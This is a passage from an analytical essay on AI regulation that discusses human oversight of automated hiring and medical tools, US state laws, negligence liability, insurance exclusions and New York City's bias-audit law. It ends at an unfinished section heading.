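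The best evidence that human review can help comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, compared with 9% under the workers' decisions.

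One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline staff had their own information. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's history, so a strange score stood out. A recruiter who sees a CV and a rank has much less to check the rank against. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, fits this explanation. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either.

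### Explanations, notice and appeal

Explanations meant to help an overseer spot mistakes can also make bad advice look convincing. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

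The effect depends on how much work it takes to check the explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants, using mazes that an AI had supposedly solved. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a wrong answer easy to detect. For the ranking system, a list of 30 weighted factors probably would not be useful, but a note that an applicant lost points for "no customer service experience" would be, because the recruiter can look for that experience in the CV.

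A more basic problem with notice is that people often don't read it. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Some 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that gave away their first-born child as payment. People would probably also miss a sentence about AI deep in an employer's privacy policy, although Article 26 might not rule out giving notice that way. A clear notice can also change the behaviour that the system measures. *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (2025), by Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, reports studies with more than 13,000 participants in which people who expected an AI to assess them stressed their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion. Applicants need notice to use their other rights, but an employer should expect it to affect the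 applications.

Appeals seem to work well for the few people who make them. KFF, a US health policy organisation, examined decisions by private Medicare insurers on whether to approve treatment in advance. In 2023, patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals appealed. These figures cover decisions made with and without AI. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate for the other refusals would presumably be lower. Even so, many people who did not appeal would probably have won. A job applicant also has to appeal early, because the employer may have filled the post by the time it admits a mistake.

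### When oversight shifts the blame

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than having no such requirement. The requirement lets an agency introduce a system that people would otherwise reject, by promising a safeguard that does not work. It also makes the reviewer look responsible if something goes wrong. In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish called the reviewer in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the reviewer absorbs the blame for a failure much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In the hiring example, a rejected woman might hear that a recruiter had made the decision, although the recruiter may have had a minute for each CV and no say in buying the software.

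In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, some parents lost their right to an explanation because an official was involved. The EU's Court of Justice has since made that harder, holding in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a ranking that in practice decides who gets an interview could count as an automated decision even if a recruiter signs off the list. Applicants could then ask for a human review and contest the result.

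Defenders of oversight reply that the experiments mostly test badly designed oversight. TechDispatch (2025), a report series from the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, questions the assumptions that overseers can do the task and will have suitable intentions. It recommends largely organisational remedies, such as fair working conditions, enough time for each review, and managers who treat oversight as an important safeguard. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also treats oversight as one control that needs robust procedures around it.

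The design of an AI tool can reduce over-reliance on its advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making 199 participants think before they accepted an AI's advice, such as having them decide before seeing the advice. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. However, participants liked them least, and an employer under time pressure may also dislike a tool that slows its recruiters down.

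The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green would let an agency rely on human oversight only if it had evidence that the proposed form works, and would add public review of whether to use the algorithm at all. The Allegheny staff might well pass such a test, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would not. Given these results, an organisation that wants to rely on oversight should have to show that it works, and a rule that merely requires a trained person to be present should not count in the system's favour.

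A written checklist cannot provide that evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with empirical tests and finds that checklists are simple to apply but may not reduce risk. Checklists could also keep growing, with items ranging from the skills an overseer needs to the longest permissible shift. An employer could instead plant known mistakes in the ranking and count how many the recruiter catches. If a recruiter catches 14 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. A precise estimate would require more planted mistakes, and the test would work best if the recruiter did not know where they were.

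### The European draft on oversight

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a partial step towards such tests. The German comment period ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to CEN.

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: a person reviews results afterwards, intervenes when the system raises an alert, or monitors it continuously. As part of its risk management, the provider has to select and document measures and consider how quickly someone would have to react. CEN also included clauses on overseers who are overloaded or face conflicts, and on cases where intervening in real time is technically impossible.

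For the ranking system, the natural choice is to review results after the system produces them, which can work if the review happens before any rejections go out. The draft has functional requirements for letting the overseer disregard, override or reverse an output. A ranking is easy to reverse on the day it is made, but reversing it does little to help a rejected applicant once someone else has the job.

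Two other parts of the draft bear on the experiments. One covers automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, with separate clauses on making overseers aware of it and testing for it. The evidence so far suggests that the testing clause will matter more, since awareness did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from bad advice. The other part covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, explains that Article 14 of the Act allows this division. The draft sets conditions for such measures and limits how much risk can remain. That should make it harder for a vendor to leave a known fault in the ranking and just tell recruiters to watch out for it.

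The draft can also help employers indirectly, because it covers training material and support for interpreting outputs. The logging draft requires logs that help deployers monitor the system. But a vendor can supply good training material and an override button without knowing whether the employer will give its recruiter one minute or ten minutes for each CV.

### What the employer must do and what it must decide

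An employer's duties depend mostly on where it is and whether it is part of the government. For the ranking of 400 applicants, the regimes compare as follows:

| Employer | What it must do | What it must decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Private company in the EU, from December 2027 | Assign competent oversight, monitor results, keep logs, inform applicants and explain decisions on request | How thorough the oversight must be and which results are unacceptable |
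| Public body in the EU, from December 2027 | The same, plus register its use and assess the impact on fundamental rights | The same, plus which impacts should stop the project |
| Canadian federal department | Complete and publish the impact assessment, then apply the safeguards for its level | How to answer questions that need judgement, and how many errors reviewers must catch |
| US federal agency | Apply the seven practices or obtain a waiver | What counts as a good enough test result or adequate oversight |
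| Private company in Canada or the US | Neither government's list applies, though discrimination law and other laws do | Which of these safeguards to adopt beyond what other laws require |

All of these regimes leave the employer to decide how many of the 360 low-ranked applications a recruiter should read, which may be the most important decision for applicants. In the earlier example, 60 of the 400 applicants would do the job well, and 30 of those 60 are outside the top 40. A recruiter who reads only the top 40 will miss all 30, however well trained she is. Reading the other 360 applications at three minutes each would take 18 hours and cancel much of the benefit of buying the software.

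A random sample is a reasonable compromise. Reading 36 of the 360 applications would take less than two hours and find about three suitable applicants on average. This would help only a few people, but it would show the employer that the ranking was missing good candidates. If the sample kept including suitable women whom the system had placed near the bottom, the employer would have a reason to stop using the system and tell the vendor. The employer should decide how many such cases would be enough before the first ranking, because it will be tempted to explain them away once the software is paid for and the vacancy is urgent.

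## US frameworks, state laws and negligence

A private employer in the United States that uses AI to rank job applicants has no federal list of safeguards to follow, since the White House's memorandum M-25-21 covers only federal agencies. The employer can use a voluntary framework from NIST. A few states have laws on automated decisions, and older discrimination and negligence law also applies. None of these sets a threshold that the ranking system must meet, so a judge, a jury or a state attorney general may have to decide afterwards how well the employer should have protected applicants.

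### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size and in any sector. It sorts the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, assign responsibilities and train staff.
- Map: describe what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks.
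- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, act on them, and stop using the system if necessary.

The functions have 72 subcategories. Each describes an outcome, usually something that the organisation has decided, assessed or documented. NIST prescribes neither the method nor the result. Dhiman notes that the framework has no certification, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, so a vendor can say it follows the framework without anyone having checked.

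Subcategory Measure 2.11, for example, calls on an organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. Vendors A and B from the earlier examples could both do that:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| What it evaluates | Its rankings of real applicants, by sex, race and age | The underlying language model's answers on a public bias benchmark |
| What it measures | Selection ratios, and how many suitable applicants from each group the system misses | The model's accuracy |
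| When | Before every release and then monthly | Once, before the first sale |
| What it documents | A report for customers | A page in an internal file |

Vendor A would discover that women are shortlisted at 67% of the rate for men. Vendor B would probably miss this disparity, because a model can score well on a general bias benchmark just by reasoning well. Another subcategory calls for organisations to determine and document how much risk they will tolerate, and Vendor B can satisfy this by writing down 60%.

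According to its website, NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House instructed it, in the AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The category on diversity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risk is an obvious candidate for deletion. NIST may keep Measure 2.11, because the instruction does not mention bias in AI systems.

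### A presumption and a defence in Colorado's first AI law

Lawmakers who want to reward careful firms but have no pass mark to cite can refer to a framework instead. Colorado did this in a 2024 law that required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law offered firms two kinds of protection if the attorney general sued them.

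One was a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the court would have assumed a deployer had used reasonable care unless the attorney general disproved it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an official summary, a deployer qualified for this presumption by carrying out the duties listed in the law. It had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment, review the system every year, notify people, and let them correct their data and appeal.

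The other protection was an affirmative defence, which the firm had to prove. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), it had to show that:

1. it had discovered the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review
2. it had cured the violation
3. it otherwise complied with the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent recognised framework, or with one that the attorney general had designated.

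If an employer's own review had found the gap between men and women in the ranking, the employer could have switched the system off, had recruiters read all 400 applications, and shown the attorney general its NIST and ISO records. If it had instead adjusted the model and raised women's chances from 67% to 75% of men's, the employer and the attorney general could have disagreed about whether the violation was cured. Neither NIST nor ISO gives a figure that would settle this.

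Both protections applied only to enforcement by the attorney general, so a rejected applicant could still have sued under discrimination law. Nobody used either protection. Colorado postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and a federal court blocked enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

### Colorado's current law

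The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the bill drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it drops the required impact assessments. The bill also drops the references to NIST and ISO/IEC 42001.

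What remains is mostly about information and review. The law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, and ranking people can count. In the hiring example, the employer would have to:

- give applicants a clear notice about the system before using it
- send each rejected applicant, within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it, with instructions for finding out more
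- tell them on request how to correct inaccurate personal data
- offer a human review of the decision on request, "to the extent commercially reasonable"
- keep records for three years.

The law defines meaningful human review in more detail than most of the texts discussed so far. The reviewer must have training and authority to change the decision, be able to learn the main factors behind the output, look at the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". For a job application, the primary evidence would presumably include the CV. A recruiter who glanced at the score and confirmed it would break this rule. But the law sets no minimum for how many of the system's mistakes reviewers must catch, so a recruiter could read every CV, miss most of the mistakes and still comply.

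The software vendor must describe the system's intended uses, training data and known limits, and notify employers of updates likely to affect its results. Such notice would help in the earlier case where the vendor replaced its language model and women's chances fell, but the employer would still have to decide which tests to repeat.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a firm normally gets 60 days to fix a violation that the attorney general thinks can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature assumed that the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee in the first financial year and set aside $46,190. With so few staff, the attorney general's office is unlikely to check many employers' human reviews.

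Colorado's attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October and must adopt final ones by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which Crenshaw found too vague to plan around. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date. California's rules on automated decisions begin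 the same day.

### Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent, so the gap in the ranking system would not be enough on its own. The attorney general would have a much better case if internal emails showed that the vendor had noticed the gap and kept it because customers preferred hiring men.

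Texas presumes that defendants used reasonable care, without first requiring an impact assessment or anything else from them. It is unclear what this presumption adds to the ban on discrimination, because the ban depends on intent, not care.

The act also protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through feedback, testing or certain other means. A defendant that discovers it through an internal review must also substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The profile, a 2024 companion to the main framework, contains more than 200 suggested actions by Dhiman's count. Unlike Colorado's first law, this part of the Texas act does not require the defendant to cure the violation. A separate provision gives every firm 60 days to do so before the attorney general can sue. Because the act refers to the "most recent version",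 NIST can change what Texas firms must follow without a vote in the Texas legislature.

Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be cured and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot, with daily fines for continuing violations. Affected people cannot sue under the act. Consumers can complain to the attorney general online, but the act's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in an employment context, so it is doubtful that job applicants can. The act also overrides local rules on AI, which would prevent Houston or Dallas from copying New York City's bias-audit law.

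### Should a flexible framework shield a firm?

California took a third approach with SB 813, which became law in September 2026 and is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The act requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving independent AI auditors, whom companies may choose to hire. As the law firm Pillsbury described the bill in April 2025, certification would have given a developer an affirmative defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The legislature dropped that defence, and an audit to a standard identified under the act is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a lawsuit over harm.

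| Law | Status | What following a framework or standard does for a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Repealed before it started | Part of a defence against the attorney general, if the firm also found and cured the violation |
| Colorado, 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Nothing specific, and compliance with the act itself is no defence under other laws |
| Texas | In force | Supports a defence against the attorney general if an internal review found the violation |
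| California, SB 813 | Signed, with criteria due by 2028 | An audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit |

A claimant can use a vendor's own records against it, so a cautious vendor might prefer not to measure how its system's results differ between men and women. Supporters of a legal defence for firms that look for faults and fix them argue that it would ease some of that fear and give firms a reason to act now rather than wait years for a numerical standard. Ohio has used this approach for data breaches since 2018, giving companies a defence if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's for cybersecurity.

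Opponents object that the firm largely decides how demanding the framework will be. If Vendor B qualifies for the same protection as Vendor A, the shield rewards paperwork. An attorney general would struggle to prove that Vendor B had not "substantially" complied with a text that specifies neither a test nor a required result. A shield that also blocked private lawsuits would make the injured person bear the loss, although that person had no part in choosing the framework or the limit. A government can also rewrite a framework for reasons unrelated to safety, as the current revision at NIST illustrates.

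The arguments for a shield are good reasons to reduce a firm's fines, because fines are meant to influence behaviour and a firm that finds and repairs its own faults has behaved well. They are much weaker reasons to limit compensation, because a patient's injury is just as serious however diligently the hospital documented its process. Colorado's first law was close to a sensible design because it required a cure and left private claims alone, but it needed a measurable definition of a cure. California's approach suits private lawsuits better, because it lets a jury give a rigorous audit more weight than a superficial one. A full defence would be easier to justify for a standard with a pass mark, such as a minimum for women's chances, because every firm with the defence would have given people the same protection.

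### How courts judge care without a standard

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, did not meet it, and so caused a harm that the law compensates. Meeting that duty means acting as a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances, and in the United States a jury usually decides whether the defendant did.

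American courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial loss, so someone denied a job interview or a loan would normally rely on discrimination or consumer law. Negligence is more useful to a patient injured by a hospital's software.

When there is no official standard, courts often look at custom, meaning what others in the trade do. But following custom does not always protect a defendant from liability, as an appeals court ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast warnings that would have sent a prudent captain into shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one tug company supplied its boats with radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an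 available device and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

A software vendor therefore cannot defend its failure to test for a particular fault just by showing that its competitors don't test for it either. Their practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a jury can reject it. Many states give custom more weight in judging how a doctor treated a patient, so a hospital may be safer than a vendor in following its peers.

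Hand proposed a more explicit test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant had been away for 21 hours. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss, failing to take the precaution is negligent when:

B < P × L

### A $40,000 safeguard

Suppose a hospital uses software to decide the order in which radiologists read scans. A staff member could check the scans at the back of the queue every day, at a cost of $40,000 a year. These checks would remove a 1% annual chance that the software delays urgent diagnoses and causes $5 million of harm to patients.

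P × L = 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $50,000

The check costs less than the expected harm, so by Hand's formula a hospital that skips it is negligent. But the margin is small. The check is worth its cost only if the yearly risk is above 0.8%, and modest changes in the assumptions reverse the result:

| Assumption | Expected harm avoided per year | Is skipping the check negligent? |
|---|---|---|
| The check removes the whole 1% risk | $50,000 | Yes |
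| The risk is only 0.5% | $25,000 | No |
| The risk is 1%, but the check catches 70% of it | $35,000 | No |
| The check catches 70%, and the loss would be $10 million | $70,000 | Yes |

L includes all of the patients' losses, not just the settlements the hospital expects to pay. A hospital that counted only its own costs would value the check less than the law requires.

The probability is the hardest figure to establish. If 20 hospitals had each used the software for five years without such an accident, they would have 100 hospital-years of experience. The chance of a clean record that long would be about 37% if the true risk were 1% a year, and about 61% if it were 0.5%. The record is therefore consistent with both risks, but the hospital is negligent only at the higher one. Each side could hire an expert who preferred the figure that helped its case. Juries rarely do this arithmetic and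 usually get a general question about reasonable care, but lawyers on both sides still argue over the same three quantities.

### What a published standard would add

A good standard would supply evidence on each part of the formula. If it described the fault, the hospital would find it hard to argue that nobody had foreseen it. If it prescribed a test, the experts could all use that test to estimate how often the software misplaces urgent scans, though they would still have to estimate how often that leads to injury. If it listed the daily check as a normal safeguard, the hospital would find it hard to call the check impractical. If most hospitals followed the standard, it would also be evidence of custom.

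American courts generally let juries consider a relevant private standard, but neither following nor ignoring it settles a negligence case. Breaking a safety law can count for more, since many states treat an unexcused breach as negligence in itself. However, obeying such a law does not by itself prove that the defendant was careful.

Following a standard may also fall short of reasonable care for practical reasons. Committees often agree on a minimum, and a reasonable hospital with better information might do more. The standard might predate the hospital's software or have been written for different patients. The hospital might have received ten complaints about delayed scans and done nothing because the software had passed its last test. Judges who applied *The T.J. Hooper* would ask whether a reasonable hospital would have investigated, whatever the standard required.

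A claimant can use the NIST framework as evidence that organisations know they should evaluate bias and monitor a system after release. It gives little guidance on probability or on how good a result has to be, so the experts would still dispute the figures that decide the case.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software relies on discrimination law rather than negligence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's platform, and all of them had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

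Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had handed it the job of rejecting applicants. She allowed the case to go ahead on the claims that the software had unequal effects by race, age and disability. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the argument that Workday was itself an employment agency.

In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on the age claim. It was open to people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through the platform since September 2020 and had not been recommended. Workday had told the court that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 she extended the action to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought.

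These rulings decided who could be sued and who could join at that stage, but not whether the software disadvantages older applicants, whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent, or what anyone is owed. The judge could still split up the collective after both sides have examined the evidence. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that job applicants cannot bring this kind of age claim, and a higher court could take the same view in this case.

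Even if Mobley's side proves a gap, Workday can defend itself by showing that a reasonable factor other than age caused it. A standard for ranking systems would help a court judge what is reasonable, for instance by specifying how a vendor should check its system's effect on older applicants. Without one, the two sides will probably have to rely on competing experts.

Under the agent ruling, any vendor may now be sued over a rejection even if the employer sent the letter. Colorado's new law goes further for discrimination claims under state law by dividing fault between vendor and employer according to their share in the violation. It also voids most contract clauses that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. The law holds a vendor liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to.

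### What insurers' exclusions imply

A firm that cannot predict what a court will require would normally buy insurance, but some insurers are reluctant to sell it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US market, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to apply them.

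The exclusions affect different people. General liability policies usually already exclude claims by employees and job applicants, so an employer would rely on its separate employment policy if a rejected applicant sued. An exclusion from cover for professional errors could hurt the ranking vendor more.

To set a premium, an insurer estimates the expected loss and adds its costs and a margin for uncertainty. For the hospital's 1% chance of a $5 million loss, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. If the insurer can only narrow the probability to between 0.2% and 5%, the expected loss could be anything from $10,000 to $250,000. A premium in the middle of that range may be too expensive for careful hospitals and a bargain for careless ones. A standard with a common test would let the insurer distinguish careful hospitals from careless ones and charge them different premiums.

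Many customers may also use the same model, a problem that standards would not solve. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals that each have a 1% annual risk of a $5 million claim. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, or $50 million, and will almost never see more than 20. If the hospitals all depend on one model with a 1% annual chance of a fault that affects everyone, the average is the same, but the insurer owes $5 billion in a year when the fault occurs. A common standard could add to this risk if every hospital passed the same test and the test missed the fault.

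So the exclusions are only partial evidence that missing standards make AI uninsurable. Insurers would worry about the short claims history and shared models even if standards existed, and an exclusion can also be a step towards selling the cover separately. Insurers excluded data breaches from general policies, sold cyber insurance instead, and later insisted on safeguards such as multi-factor authentication. Something similar has begun for AI. In 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and offered insurance alongside it. If that model spreads, private insurers could set the thresholds that AI systems must meet. They would set them mainly to avoid expensive claims, so harm to people who rarely sue, such as rejected applicants, would count for little.

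### The White House accord

In the federal government's newest initiative, several companies that develop AI models signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the commitments are voluntary and that "super intelligence" simply means AI.

Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Internal controls are a company's own checks on its work, such as rules on who may approve a release and how staff report a problem.

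The accord applies to the ranking vendor, the employer or the hospital only if it is one of the six signatories. It could still affect the others if their products use a signatory's model, because a developer with better controls might find a fault earlier and warn its customers. If the government publishes the minimum standards, a claimant could present them as evidence of what large developers consider practicable. A signatory that publicly promised to meet the standards and did not could face a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat breaking even a voluntary public promise as a deceptive practice.

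## Audits of AI systems without an agreed pass mark

The companies in the White House accord are to hire auditors before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a requirement that employers have their hiring software audited for bias, but it has never decided what result the software must reach to pass.

An audit compares evidence about a system with a set of criteria and reports the outcome to someone who can act on it. For the applicant-ranking system it would need:

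- Criteria: a rule that separates good results from bad ones, such as a minimum of 90% for women's chances relative to men's.
- Evidence: real rankings, with the sex, race and age of the applicants.
- Access: enough of the data and software to check what the vendor says about them.
- Independence: an auditor who loses nothing by reporting a bad result.
- A consequence: a duty to repair the system or stop using it if it fails.

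An auditor without criteria can still measure the gap between men and women, but must either leave readers to judge it or apply the client's own limit. Under the client's limit, Vendor B passes with 60%. When accountants carry out specified checks and report the findings without an opinion, they call the work "agreed-upon procedures" rather than an audit. People who see the word "audit" usually expect an opinion.

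### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of these, such as Hispanic women, then divides each share by the highest one. The result is the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule also uses. For women in the hiring example, it is 0.67. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the share selected with the share of each group that scores above the median.

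The employer must publish a summary on its website that gives the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

No ratio makes a tool unlawful under this law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". The employer could publish a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.2, and keep using the tool, though discrimination law would still apply. The city did not adopt the four-fifths rule as a limit. It also set no rules for test data or statistical significance, and auditors need no official approval.

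### How a correct calculation can mislead

An auditor may pool data from different jobs, and even from different employers. Suppose one employer uses the same tool for two jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Analyst | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 1.25 |

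Women have 75% of men's chances of getting each job, but their success rate is higher when the jobs are pooled because most women applied for the job that was easier to get. The published audit would show 1.0 for women and 0.8 for men. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that the city's guidance does not address the difference between per-job and pooled results, and that the guidance's worked example appears to pool all the data.

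Comparing scores at the median can also miss a gap. The employer in the hiring example shortlists the top 10%, but an audit of the scores would compare the shares of men and women who score in the top half. If 102 of the 200 men and 98 of the 200 women score above the median, the ratio is 0.96, although women are still two-thirds as likely as men to be shortlisted.

Missing data cause the most trouble in practice. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and 20 more applicants did not give their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would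 fall to 0.75.

The researchers made this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked such data. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants came from one group, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. The researchers thought this case unlikely, and under a milder assumption the share was 28%.

About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data rather than data from real applicants, and in at least one of them the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit does the required calculations but cannot show how the tool treats anyone.

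### The search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues drew 391 employers at random from a list made up largely of firms that hire Cornell University graduates. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell students looked for audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers whether the search had missed anything.

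| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs open | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without New York City jobs open | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

One explanation for the low numbers is that many employers broke the law. In related interviews, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a motive to do this because a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year at the top rate, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a claimant in a more expensive discrimination case.

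Another possible explanation is that employers decided the law did not cover them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer that rejects 360 applicants without reading their applications is clearly covered. A competitor with the same software could say that its recruiters give the ranking and the CV equal weight, and publish no audit. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

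Employers may also make little use of these tools. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, but they count products the law doesn't cover, such as software that schedules interviews. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry estimate. That difference is weak evidence that companies are evading the law, since some of this software may do little more than file applications.

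Employers' discretion is the best-supported explanation for the missing audits, though the interviews also show some non-compliance. But 26 replies is a small sample, and a firm that had broken the law would have good reason to claim it was exempt. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The city could resolve most of this uncertainty by requiring every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and why it thinks each one is exempt.

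Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The results differ partly because the second figure counts audits rather than ratios, and a single report can contain dozens of ratios. The later collection was also much larger. With so many small groups, some low ratios will occur by chance, and an auditor who has no rule on significance cannot say which ones matter.

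### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

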